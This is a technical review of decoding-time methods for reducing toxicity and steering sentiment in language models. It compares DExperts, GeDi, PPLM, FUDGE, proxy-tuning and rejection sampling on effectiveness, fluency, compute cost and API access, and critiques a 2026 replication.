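Liu and colleagues chose α = 2 after measuring toxicity and perplexity at values from 1.0 to 2.2. As α increases, toxicity gradually falls and perplexity gradually rises. They saw the same pattern for sentiment, with α between −3.4 and 3.4, and chose 3.2 because beyond it each further loss of fluency brought a smaller gain in control. They conclude that a user could set α to suit the application.

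A curve that is smooth over a limited range may not stay smooth beyond it. In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a failure they call attribute collapse, in which fluency drops rapidly past a critical control strength and the text becomes unusable. In their example, the task is to continue "The painting" with positive text. A model of positive text gives "good" a probability of 0.10 and "of" 0.03, while a model of negative text gives them 0.01 and 0.05. Under GeDi's formula, "good" then gets a rating of 0.909 and "of" gets 0.375, although "The painting good" is ungrammatical. Raising these ratings to a high power widens the gap until words with the right sentiment displace the words needed to form a sentence. To prevent this, Zhong and colleagues replace each probability $P$ with $-1/\ln P$ before comparing the two models, which brings the ratings closer together, to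 0.667 and 0.46.

They demonstrated the collapse with a GeDi-style rule, not DExperts. The DExperts ratios in this example are further apart, at 10 and 0.6, which should make the collapse worse. But if "good" is outside the base model's nucleus after "The painting", DExperts can't generate it at any value of α. The point at which DExperts collapses is therefore hard to predict, and it may depend more on the truncation than on α.

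### A replication in 2026

In May 2026, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, published a replication of DExperts. They steered GPT-2 Small with the expert and anti-expert that Liu and colleagues had released, and had Perspective score one continuation per prompt. They ran three tests:

| Test | Prompts | Tokens written | Toxic outputs | Time per output |
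|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | RealToxicityPrompts | 20 | 4.2% | 0.2 s |
| DExperts | RealToxicityPrompts | 20 | 0% | 2.0 s |
| DExperts | ToxiGen | 30 | 1.5% | 3.2 s |

ToxiGen is a collection of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, nearly all without slurs or swearing. Surana and colleagues conclude that DExperts eliminates explicit toxicity but is brittle against implicit hate speech. They also conclude that hard prompts carry a "double penalty" because the method takes longer on them and still does worse.

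Only the first has much support. The figure for GPT-2 alone agrees with the original work, where a toxicity probability of 0.52 over 25 continuations implies that at least 2.9 percent of all continuations were toxic. The steered result is better than the original, where Liu and colleagues' small expert and anti-expert gave a toxicity probability of 0.118, which implies that at least 0.5 percent were toxic. Surana and colleagues don't give the number of prompts, and a sample of a few hundred could easily contain no toxic outputs even if the true rate were 0.5 percent. If none of 300 outputs is toxic, the true rate may still be as high as 1 percent.

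The two RealToxicityPrompts runs also differ in more than the steering. Surana and colleagues list a repetition penalty, which makes tokens already in the text less likely, only for the steered runs. That penalty could account for some of the fall from 4.2 percent, though probably only a small part, since it doesn't prevent a first insult. Running GPT-2 with the penalty but without the experts would have shown how much.

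Surana and colleagues added the penalty and lowered α from 2 to 1.5 because the steered text was repetitive. Liu and colleagues reported no such problem at α = 2, and their text was about as varied as plain GPT-2's. One reason for the difference may be that the replication used a smaller base model. Another may be truncation, because Surana and colleagues give the formula without the step that first truncates the base model's output distribution. They call the output quality acceptable but report no measure of fluency or variety, so it is unclear how well the two changes worked.

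The claim about implicit hate speech lacks a baseline, because Surana and colleagues never ran GPT-2 on ToxiGen without steering. If unsteered GPT-2 would have written toxic text for 2 percent of these prompts, DExperts barely helped. If it would have done so for 50 percent, DExperts removed nearly all the toxicity and helped more on ToxiGen than on the ordinary prompts. The higher figure is plausible, because Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* that two Llama 2 models without instruction tuning wrote toxic text for 67 and 70 percent of their ToxiGen prompts.

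Sample size is a problem here too. With 200 prompts in each test, the difference between 0 and 1.5 percent would be three toxic outputs, which could easily be due to chance.

About half of the 274,000 statements in *ToxiGen* are benign, according to Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), although Surana and colleagues describe them all as implicit hate. Hartvigsen and colleagues included benign statements so that toxicity classifiers would learn that mentioning a minority isn't an insult. They prompted GPT-3 with hateful example sentences to generate hateful statements and with neutral examples to generate benign ones. Surana and colleagues took their prompts from set positions in the dataset, so the share of neutral prompts in their test is unknown. Perspective may also have missed some of the toxic outputs, since Hartvigsen and colleagues show subtly hateful sentences that it rates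 as harmless.

DExperts runs three models once for each token and combines their logits, whatever the text is about, so the difficulty of a prompt can't explain the double penalty. The ToxiGen outputs could be 30 tokens long instead of 20, which would by itself raise the time from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds. The other 0.2 seconds may come from the prompts, because a list of example sentences takes longer to process than half a sentence.

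Their software is ten times slower on ordinary prompts, but that slowdown isn't typical of the method. Running three models of equal size should take about three times as long as running one. Liu and colleagues measured 0.094 seconds for GPT-2 Large alone, 0.186 with a small expert and anti-expert, and 0.334 with large ones. The extra slowdown might come from reprocessing the whole prefix for every new token instead of storing the keys and values.

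### Contrastive decoding

Subtracting one model's predictions from another's can improve text even when neither model has seen labelled data. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, subtract a small language model from a large one of the same family. They name DExperts as the closest earlier work. A small model repeats itself and loses the thread more often than a large one does, so it can stand in for an anti-expert that nobody has to train. Each token's score is

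$$\log p_{\text{large}}(v) - \log p_{\text{small}}(v)$$

and the software searches for the continuation with the highest total. The base model has disappeared from the formula, or rather the large model does both jobs. It provides the contrast, and it also decides which tokens are allowed, namely those at least a tenth as likely as its top choice.

This cutoff matters even more than the truncation in DExperts, because the score has no other term that favours likely words. In one example, the highest-scoring token was "NetMessage", a piece of computer code that made no sense in the sentence. The large model gave it a probability of three in a billion, but the small model's was tens of thousands of times lower. The score can also be too low for an obvious continuation. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99 percent, so the difference between them is almost zero and a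 worse token can score higher. The cutoff also prevents this error by leaving "orn" as the only candidate. When Li, Holtzman and colleagues removed the cutoff, perplexity rose from about 18 to 200,000.

With the cutoff in place, human raters judged the contrastive text more coherent than nucleus-sampled text 2.6 times as often as they judged it less coherent, averaged over three kinds of text and two large models. The gain was greatest when the largest model was paired with the smallest as its anti-expert. But an even simpler model, which only counts three-word sequences, made a poor anti-expert, apparently because its mistakes have too little in common with the large model's.

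The formula also covers a softer form of the no-repeat rule. If the small model is an n-gram model fitted to the text written so far, subtracting it makes recent n-grams less likely instead of banning them. At a very low temperature, the effect approaches a full ban.

### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues applied the DExperts rule to instruction tuning itself. In proxy-tuning, the expert is a small model after tuning and the anti-expert is the same model before it. Their difference stands in for what tuning would have done to a larger model:

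$$\tilde{p} = \text{softmax}\big(z_{\text{large}} + z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}}\big)$$

This is DExperts with α = 1. Grouping the terms differently gives $z_{\text{small, tuned}} + (z_{\text{large}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}})$, which is the small tuned model's logits plus the difference that contrastive decoding uses. One can therefore describe the result either as a large model that gets its chat behavior from the small tuned model, or as a small chat model with added knowledge from the large one.

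Proxy-tuning was used to steer the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 with the 7-billion version and its chat version. On ToxiGen, toxic responses fell from 70.4 to 0.1 percent for the 13-billion model and from 67.4 percent to zero for the 70-billion one. Over five measures of knowledge, reasoning and safety, proxy-tuning closed 91 percent of the gap between the untuned 13-billion model and Meta's own chat version, and 88 percent of the gap for the 70-billion model.

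Individual results vary widely around these averages. The 70-billion-parameter model solved 9.6 percent of a set of school maths problems without tuning, 32.0 percent with proxy-tuning and 51.8 percent in the official chat version, so proxy-tuning closed only about half of that gap. It scored higher than the official version on one measure of truthfulness, which raises the average. The toxicity result is also weaker evidence for the arithmetic than it looks, because the small chat model produced no toxic responses on its own. A user who cared only about safety could have run just the small model. Proxy-tuning adds the larger model's ability and apparently preserves that safety.

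Much of the borrowed behaviour is phrasing. The tokens that most often rose in probability appear in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide". Raising α, which sets the strength of the steering, made answers to misleading questions more truthful, up to the highest value tested, 2.0. But the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4, probably because a more strongly steered model declines to answer more often.

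Proxy-tuning needs the large model's probabilities, and companies now share fewer of them than OpenAI did for Ada. For GPT-3.5, Liu, Han and colleagues could see only the five most likely tokens and couldn't continue a partly written answer, so they were limited to multiple-choice questions about recent news. They used an expert trained on articles retrieved for those questions. Accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 percent, which is statistically significant but small for such favourable training data. The test also didn't involve writing text.

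*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) later removed the need for the models to share a vocabulary by combining predictions for single bytes instead of tokens. Llama 3.1 steered this way did better than both the untuned model and the small tuned expert. Results on reasoning are mixed. In a preliminary test in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026), a tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters steered one with 1.7 billion on problems that a tuned model of the larger size had failed. The steered model solved more of these problems than simple retrying did on a test about program behaviour, but fewer on a test of hard science questions.

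*Proxy Policy Steering* (2026) applies the idea to robots. It steers a large, fixed control model using the difference between the outputs of a small model trained on the task and a matching reference model. When the researchers subtracted the large model's output instead of the reference model's, the success rate fell from 64 to 55 percent. The small model makes errors that the large one doesn't, so this subtraction leaves them in the steering signal as if they were part of the task. The version of DExperts without an expert had the same problem with the style of online comments.

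## Which method removes the most toxicity, and what happens to the text?

DExperts removed more toxicity than any other single method in both of the large tests that included it, while word filters helped only a little. PPLM is harder to rank because it did best in one test and made no difference in another. FUDGE is even harder to rank because its inventors never tested it on toxicity, and a later comparison that includes it mixes results from different experiments.

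### Four tests on the same prompts

Between 2020 and 2022, four groups tested several methods on RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), and Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large (774 million). In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained their own 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web pages already filtered with a list of bad words. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

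Some of the tested methods don't steer the model during decoding. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) changes the model's weights by training it further on clean text. Gehman and colleagues scored an open replica of GPT-2's training data with Perspective, kept the least toxic 2 percent, about 150,000 documents, and trained GPT-2 on them for three passes. Rejection sampling with a limit replaces each toxic draft with a new one, but after four toxic drafts it returns the least toxic of them.

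The table shows the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts.

| Method | GPT-2 Small (2020) | GPT-2 Large (2021) | 1.4-billion model (2021) | 1.3-billion model (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.48 | 0.520 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Word filter | 0.43 | – | – | 0.47 |
| DAPT | 0.23 | 0.360 | – | 0.33 |
| Rejecting drafts | – | – | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| PPLM | 0.17 (10 continuations) | 0.518 | 0.25 | – |
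| GeDi | – | 0.217 | – | – |
| DExperts | – | 0.128 | – | 0.11 |

Three of these results hold up well. A word filter lowers the toxicity figure by about a tenth, DAPT by 31 to 52 percent, and DExperts by 75 to 78 percent. DExperts also had the lowest score of any single method that Wang and colleagues tried, even though they were promoting a form of retraining. That is stronger evidence than its win in the test by Liu and colleagues, who invented it.

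They also built it from different models, using the DAPT model from the table as the expert and a model trained on 150,000 toxic web documents, instead of online comments, as the anti-expert. The DAPT model alone reached 0.33, so most of the improvement came from the contrast between the two models. Liu and colleagues found the same with models trained on comments. When their non-toxic expert generated text by itself, toxicity probability was 0.464, not much below that of plain GPT-2.

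All the methods do much worse on toxic prompts. The 1.3-billion-parameter model had a toxicity probability of 0.90 on these without any intervention, 0.86 with a word filter, 0.79 after DAPT and 0.47 with DExperts.

### Retraining on clean text

DAPT is less effective on larger models. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.28 for a model with 126 million parameters, but only from 0.51 to 0.39 for one with 530 billion. Model size may therefore partly explain why DAPT worked better for Gehman and colleagues than for Liu and colleagues.

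The choice of clean text matters too. Further training on harmless comments from a Jigsaw competition slightly raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's toxicity probability, to 0.53. Wang and colleagues suspect that those comments were still more toxic on average than the other training texts. They did best with text the model had written itself. They collected its least toxic documents, had it continue the first half of each, and trained it on the least toxic 50% of the results. This gave a toxicity probability of 0.26 with a third as many documents as DAPT. Adding DExperts reduced it to 0.07.

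Welbl and colleagues instead removed toxic documents before training. Their strictest filter dropped every document that Perspective scored above 0.05, which left 22 percent of C4. Toxicity probability fell from 0.44 to 0.17, but the resulting model predicted ordinary text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, with 417 million parameters.

### Why PPLM came first in one test and last in another

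Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt for every method except PPLM, which was so slow that they drew only 10. Fewer draws mean fewer chances of a toxic one. If all non-toxic prompts were equally risky, GPT-2's 0.48 over 25 continuations would become

$$1 - 0.52^{10/25} \approx 0.23$$

over 10. Unequal risk makes the figure higher. In the extreme case, 48 percent of prompts always lead to toxic text and the rest never do, and the number of draws makes no difference at all. The right baseline for PPLM's 0.17 therefore lies between 0.23 and 0.48, which means that PPLM cut toxicity probability by somewhere between 26 and 65 percent.

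Reversing the calculation gives PPLM a score between 0.17 and 0.37 over 25 continuations. DAPT scored 0.23, so the test can't show which of the two was better.

PPLM also ran on GPT-2 Medium rather than GPT-2 Small. This probably mattered little, since both models had a toxicity probability of 0.47 when Gehman and colleagues compared them without steering. The sampling rule may have mattered more. PPLM sampled from the ten most likely tokens, while the other methods sampled from the nucleus, which is often much larger and can include more unusual words. Running GPT-2 Medium without steering, with ten continuations and sampling from the ten most likely tokens, would have separated PPLM's effect from these differences.

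Liu and colleagues tested PPLM with 25 continuations and nucleus sampling, as they did the other methods. They used 1,000 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about three points, so chance doesn't explain PPLM's toxicity score of 0.518. PPLM's gradients changed the text, raising perplexity from 25.5 to 32.6, but barely reduced toxicity.

One possible cause is the classifier, which Liu and colleagues had to retrain because GPT-2 Large has longer hidden-state vectors. Another is the step size. They tried values from 0.02 to 0.40 on only 20 prompts and chose 0.20, ten times the value Gehman and colleagues used. A toxicity probability measured on 20 prompts has a standard error of about 11 points, so they could easily have chosen a poor value.

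Welbl and colleagues searched for PPLM settings that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones, and used a step size of 15 with 15 moves per token. With these settings, PPLM lowered toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.25, but on toxic prompts it lowered it only from 0.87 to 0.76. Step sizes aren't directly comparable between models, but a range from 0.02 to 15 suggests that PPLM needs careful tuning for each model.

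### Does rejecting toxic drafts work as well as steering?

Welbl and colleagues filtered drafts with BERT, a small language model they had trained as a classifier on rated comments, and kept Perspective for the final measurement. The filter accepted a draft only if BERT scored it below 0.01. On non-toxic prompts, this lowered toxicity probability to 0.05, compared with 0.25 for PPLM. Combining the filter with PPLM lowered it to 0.03, although the results table labels both rows as the standard model with the filter. On toxic prompts, the filter reached 0.31, and 0.23 with PPLM added.

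The order was the same when the model wrote up to 100 tokens, with any unfinished sentence cut off. Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was then 0.37 without intervention, 0.22 with PPLM and 0.02 with the filter.

Four drafts are enough for most prompts. Suppose that a prompt leads to toxic text 20 percent of the time and that the judge never makes a mistake. All four drafts are then toxic only 0.16 percent of the time, so the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 falls from 99.6 percent to 4 percent. But if the prompt leads to toxic text half the time, the chance is still 80 percent. Rejection therefore works much better on ordinary prompts than on those that often lead to toxic text, where allowing more drafts would help.

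Wang and colleagues also allowed four drafts, but their toxicity probability fell only from 0.51 to 0.28. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the method. They used Perspective both to judge drafts and to measure the results, so a returned text could be toxic only if all four drafts were. If the drafts were independent, the model would have to write toxic text in at least 17 percent of its continuations for 28 percent of prompts to return a toxic text in 25 attempts. GPT-2's toxicity probability is close to 0.51, but only 4.2 percent of its continuations were toxic in the replication by Surana and colleagues. Either the drafts were too similar or the software rejected fewer of them than the description implies.

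If Welbl and colleagues' result is the better guide, rejecting drafts does at least as well as DExperts. Rejection scores 0.05 on non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.11 and 0.128 for DExperts, and 0.31 on toxic prompts, compared with 0.47. These figures come from different models, and Perspective may have changed between the tests. Still, they make rejection the obvious baseline for any steering method, and Liu and colleagues did not include it.

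### Fluency, variety and human ratings

Liu and colleagues measured the quality of the text that each method produced from GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 25.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 32.6 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 31.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 60.0 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 32.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

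The variety of the generated text hardly changes, but perplexity rises by about a quarter with DExperts and more than doubles with GeDi. GeDi's recommended settings penalize repeated tokens, which pushes the model towards less likely words and may account for some of that increase.

Human raters found DExperts as fluent as GPT-2, and they judged it less toxic than GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi more often than more toxic. Liu and colleagues showed them 960 pairs of continuations, each pair to three people. DExperts led GPT-2 on toxicity by ten percentage points. This lead is small compared with the fall in toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128, partly because the pairs were chosen at random and most of what GPT-2 writes is harmless.

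The results from Wang and colleagues look much worse for DExperts. It raised perplexity from 10.2 to 19.9 and lowered average accuracy on nine tests of reading and common sense from 54.3 to 46.2 percent, slightly below that of an unsteered model a tenth of the size. DAPT left both almost unchanged, with perplexity at 10.4 and accuracy at 54.7 percent.

But this perplexity measures how well the steered model predicts existing web text, not how natural its own writing is. DExperts normally truncates the base model's unlikely tokens, giving them a probability of zero. A single such token in the test text makes perplexity infinite, as Wang and colleagues report for the word filter, so their finite figure for DExperts must come from a version without truncation. That version keeps the unlikely tokens, for which the ratio of expert to anti-expert probabilities is least reliable. The drop in accuracy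 is more worrying for anyone who wants the steered model to both answer questions and continue text, although it may also come from the version without truncation.

A filter can also do real damage without raising perplexity on existing text by much. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text of $n$ tokens with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) rises by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$. A filter that rejected each 100-token text on some subject 99 percent of the time would therefore raise perplexity on that subject by less than 5 percent.

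Welbl and colleagues' annotators found little difference in quality between the methods. The shares of text that the annotators rated grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt stayed within four percentage points of the standard model's. PPLM's result is partly due to the researchers removing its most repetitive outputs before the annotators saw them.

### Steering sentiment

Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on sentiment, where the task can be much harder. They used GPT-2 Large to generate 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts, then sorted the prompts by how many continuations were positive. Neutral prompts had 12 or 13, negative prompts had none and positive prompts had at least 24. The table shows how often each method produced the target sentiment, according to an automatic classifier.

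| Method | Neutral prompt, positive text | Negative prompt, positive text | Positive prompt, negative text | Perplexity of positive text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50.0% | 0% | 0.9% | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 10.3% | 142.1 |
| DAPT | 77.2% | 14.2% | 12.6% | 30.5 |
| Expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 64.3 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 60.4% | 58.4 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 64.0% | 45.8 |

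In sentiment control, DExperts, GeDi, DAPT and PPLM ranked in the same order as for toxicity, and the gaps were widest when the prompt's sentiment was opposite to the target. DAPT did well on neutral prompts but poorly on opposing ones, as it did on toxic prompts. The positive expert alone did better than DExperts on negative prompts, but it was trained on film reviews and tended to steer every text towards films.

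PPLM's poor sentiment result has the same weakness as its toxicity result, since Liu and colleagues lacked the resources to search for new settings for sentiment. They attribute the high perplexity to occasional outputs that broke down completely.

Human ratings mostly agree with the classifier. When the task was to turn a positive prompt negative, raters preferred DExperts in 62 to 78 percent of comparisons with every other method except GeDi. GeDi nearly matched DExperts on sentiment, but its text was less fluent and strayed further from the topic.

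### Where FUDGE fits

None of the four early tests includes FUDGE. Weng and colleagues list it beside the others in their 2025 paper on TRACE, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.302 and a toxicity probability of 0.371. They took most of their figures for rival methods from earlier papers, including Liu and colleagues' 2021 results for PPLM, DAPT, GeDi and DExperts. Their toxicity probability for plain GPT-2 Large is new, at 0.254, which is less than half of the 0.520 that Liu and colleagues measured with the same procedure. Changes to Perspective between the two measurements probably explain most of that gap. Whether FUDGE made GPT-2 somewhat less toxic or more toxic depends on whether the baseline is 0.520 or 0.254.

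FUDGE's two toxicity figures are also hard to reconcile. DAPT has almost the same toxicity probability but a far higher expected maximum, 0.428. DExperts has almost the same expected maximum but a toxicity probability only a third as high. FUDGE's perplexity is 13.0, half that of plain GPT-2, and Weng and colleagues treat this low value as a likely sign of repetitive text. These numbers can't be used to rank FUDGE.

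The same paper does contain a sound comparison between steering and retraining, because Weng and colleagues ran both themselves. They retrained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two texts. TRACE and DPO both lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.026, but TRACE kept Dist-2 at 0.87, while DPO reduced it to 0.76. On Google's Gemma 2B, TRACE lowered toxicity probability from 0.23 to 0.02, and DPO lowered it to 0.06. Since TRACE steers by predicting how the text will end, these results are good evidence for FUDGE's central idea, though not for its way of making the prediction.

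### A different order in 2026

Saglam and Kalogerias reran every method they compared instead of relying on old scores. They used GPT-2 Large and 1,199 of the prompts that most reliably lead to toxic text, and drew three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1. At least one of the three was toxic for 63.9 percent of prompts without steering, 56.2 percent with DExperts and 25.0 percent with GeDi. Liu and colleagues had found the opposite order for DExperts and GeDi.

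The low temperature is the most likely cause. Dividing logits by 0.1 raises every probability to the tenth power before rescaling. In the neighbour example, "friendly" would go from 40 to almost 95 percent. After a hostile prompt, the word that becomes this probable may be an insult. If the software applies the temperature before it truncates the base model's distribution, the nucleus will often contain only that word, and DExperts can't replace it. If it truncates first, DExperts should work well, because the software would almost always pick the word with the best combined score. GeDi's recommended settings also steer very strongly, which helps against such a lopsided distribution.

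RAD, short for reward-augmented decoding, did better than both. Like FUDGE, it uses a trained model to score each candidate continuation of the prefix, then raises the logits of those that score well. At the weakest of three settings, 12.0 percent of prompts led to toxic text, and perplexity was 5.5, compared with 7.5 for GeDi. At the strongest, 4.6 percent of prompts led to toxic text, and perplexity was 7.2. Saglam and Kalogerias's method reached 0.3 percent, but Perspective both guided it and measured the results.

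Perplexity is a poor measure of quality in this test. Plain GPT-2 scored 4.1 because sampling at such a low temperature is close to greedy decoding, which produces repetitive loops. Steered text with a perplexity of 7 may therefore read better than the unsteered text.

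## What do the methods cost, and who can run them?

Banning words barely slows generation, while GPT-2 Large takes two to four times as long with DExperts and about 270 times as long with PPLM. Anyone who has a model's weights can run all four methods. Outside developers mostly can't run them on the most capable commercial models, because the companies' interfaces no longer return token probabilities.

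### Work per token

A forward pass through a language model takes roughly one multiplication per parameter for each new token, so parameter counts give a rough measure of the compute required. Banning n-grams needs no extra passes. The software can keep a table that links the opening tokens of each banned n-gram to its last token, and look up the most recent tokens in it at every step.

PPLM needs far more computation than the other methods. Each gradient step takes a forward pass for the current token, another for the blended token that the classifier scores, and a backward pass through both. The backward pass takes one to two times as much computation as the two forward passes, so each step is equivalent to four to six forward passes. With ten steps per token, PPLM uses 40 to 60 times as much computation as the base model.

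The computation FUDGE adds hardly depends on the base model. At each step, its LSTM only has to process one new token for each of the 200 candidates. The LSTM has about 1.5 million parameters, so this takes about 300 million multiplications. That would almost double the computation for GPT-2 Medium but add less than half a percent for a 70-billion-parameter model. Yang and Klein's topic test needed more computation because the classifier had to estimate the probability of every word on the topic list for every candidate.

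DExperts triples the computation if the expert and anti-expert are each as large as the base model. In proxy-tuning, two 7-billion-parameter models steered a 70-billion-parameter model and added only 20 percent to its computation.

### Measured times

Liu and colleagues timed most of these methods on one graphics card, with continuations of up to 20 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many parameters each method runs per token, as a multiple of GPT-2 Large's parameter count. GeDi's model counts twice, once for each control code.

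| Method | Seconds per continuation | Time relative to GPT-2 Large | Parameters relative to GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, or DAPT | 0.094 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DExperts, small pair | 0.186 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| DExperts, medium pair | 0.240 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| DExperts without an expert | 0.248 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| DExperts, large pair | 0.334 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 | – |

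The reported slowdown from DExperts, two to three times, is slightly too low for the large expert and anti-expert pair. All four versions of DExperts take 0.05 to 0.06 seconds longer than expected from their parameter counts. This looks like a fixed overhead, perhaps from combining the logits and starting each model's calculations, and it would matter less with larger models.

The small pair is the best choice if toxicity is the main concern. It removed slightly more toxicity than the large pair in just over half the time, but its text had higher perplexity (38.2 versus 32.4).

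In Liu and colleagues' test, PPLM took about 100 times as long as DExperts. Gehman and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown relative to the base model than Liu and colleagues did. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, 70 times as long as the 0.2 seconds GPT-2 took. Batching, which means generating many texts at once, may explain part of the difference. GPT-2 Large took half as long per continuation in Liu and colleagues' test as the much smaller GPT-2 Small took in Gehman and colleagues', so Liu and colleagues probably used batches for GPT-2 and may not have done so for PPLM. A faster graphics card could also explain GPT-2 Large's time, but not why PPLM was slower relative to GPT-2 in that test.

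The main test by Liu and colleagues uses 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. At these speeds, it would take 6.5 hours for plain GPT-2, 23 hours for DExperts with the large pair and 73 days for PPLM. They ran PPLM on a tenth of the prompts, which would still take a week.

FUDGE's times come from a different test, in which Yang and Klein generated 420 passages of 80 tokens. FUDGE took at most 15 minutes, about two seconds per passage, while PPLM took "a few hours", so FUDGE was something like ten times as fast. Yang and Klein give no time for plain GPT-2, so it isn't clear how much FUDGE slows down the base model.

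DExperts can also be much slower than in the table. In the 2026 replication, it took ten times as long as GPT-2 Small. One possible cause is model size, since steering GPT-2 Small with the large pair means running 13 times as many parameters per token as GPT-2 Small alone. Another is reprocessing the whole prefix at every step. With a 12-token prompt and a 20-token continuation, each model then processes 430 tokens instead of 31, about 14 times as many. The time rises less than that, because a graphics card can process the tokens of a prefix in parallel. Running the three models at the same time on separate graphics cards could take little longer than running the slowest one alone, because their outputs are combined only at the end of each step.

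On most prompts, rejecting toxic drafts takes less compute than running DExperts. If 4.2 percent of GPT-2's drafts are toxic, as in the replication, and the software stops after four drafts, it writes an average of 1.04 to 1.13 drafts per prompt, depending on how much the toxic ones cluster on a few prompts. It also has to run a classifier on each draft, and a strict classifier will discard some harmless ones. Even writing all four drafts is only slightly slower than running DExperts with the large pair. However, the reader can't see any text until a draft has been finished and checked.

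### How n-gram blocking can become slow

A no-repeat rule can slow generation noticeably when the software implements it inefficiently. In *FastSeq*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2021) profiled BART, a model that summarises news articles, as it ran in the widely used FairSeq library with a ban on repeated 3-grams. The ban took about 25 percent of the generation time, although it involves no neural network.

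They found two causes: the software moved data back and forth between the graphics card and the main processor, and it scanned the text one token at a time. It repeated the scan at every step, so the total work grew with the square of the text's length, from about 1,250 comparisons at 50 tokens to about 50 million at 10,000.

Moving the data once, before the scan, cut the ban's running time from 4,477 to 585 milliseconds. Yan and colleagues then wrote a version that runs entirely on the graphics card. It checks all the earlier n-grams at once by giving each its own thread, a small unit of work. This version took 7.8 milliseconds, and the ban's share of the total time fell to about 1 percent.

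The problem mainly affects no-repeat rules, whose list of n-grams grows with the text. A fixed blocklist only needs checking against the last few tokens, however long the text is.

### Memory

At two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 Large takes up 1.5 gigabytes of memory, and DExperts with a large expert and anti-expert takes up 4.6. Adding an expert and anti-expert of 7 billion parameters each to a 70-billion-parameter model raises the total from 140 to 168 gigabytes. Both also need memory for their own stored keys and values. FUDGE's classifier is tiny by comparison. PPLM adds no second language model, but it has to keep the intermediate results of each forward pass in memory until the backward pass has used them.

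Memory affects speed because it limits how many texts a graphics card can process at once. Yan and colleagues cut BART's stored keys and values from 6.3 to 1.8 gigabytes by removing duplicates. That let them process 128 articles at a time instead of 32, and throughput rose from 8.1 to 18.4 articles per second. An expert and anti-expert take up memory, so fewer texts fit. A provider with many users may therefore lose more throughput than you would expect from the times for a single continuation.

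### Preparation

| Method | What someone has to prepare | What it needs from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Word or n-gram ban | A list, or nothing for a no-repeat rule | A way to block tokens at each step |
| PPLM | A word list, or labelled texts and a classifier for each base model | Weights and internal activations |
| FUDGE | Labelled texts, or generated texts and an automatic judge | Probabilities of about 200 top tokens |
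| DExperts | Examples of toxic and harmless text, and two fine-tuned models | Probabilities of about 100 top tokens |

Training DExperts can be very quick. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues had only about 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative film reviews, and fine-tuning took about half a minute for each small model and three minutes for each large one. Fine-tuning the pair of small toxicity models took three hours, nearly all of it for the expert.

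DAPT takes longer to train than the small DExperts pair but doesn't slow the model down afterwards. Liu and colleagues trained their DAPT model on 63 million tokens in three passes, which would take about 30 hours at the speed of their large expert's training. The small DExperts pair takes 27 fewer hours to train but adds 0.092 seconds to every continuation, so DAPT takes less total time after about a million continuations. A popular service would reach that number quickly, but DAPT would give it less protection than DExperts.

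If a developer replaces the base model with another that uses the same tokens, FUDGE's classifier and the DExperts pair still work, but PPLM needs a new classifier.

### Access through commercial interfaces

OpenAI no longer offers the 100 log-probabilities per step that let Liu and colleagues steer GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current limit is 20, and newer reasoning models may not support every setting. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, returns none. The changelog's November entry for the GPT-6.2 models doesn't mention log-probabilities.

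Some of OpenAI's other models still provide log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with reasoning switched off, which is possible in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Twenty candidate tokens may be enough for some steering, as in the experiment that steered Llama 3.1 with Detoxify. But the developer also has to choose a token and have the model continue from it, whereas chat interfaces are designed to return whole messages.

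The same interface has a token-bias setting, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to a token's logit before sampling. A value of −100 should ban the token. This is enough to block a swear word that is a single token, but the bias applies throughout the response, so it can't block "atonic" only when it follows "cat".

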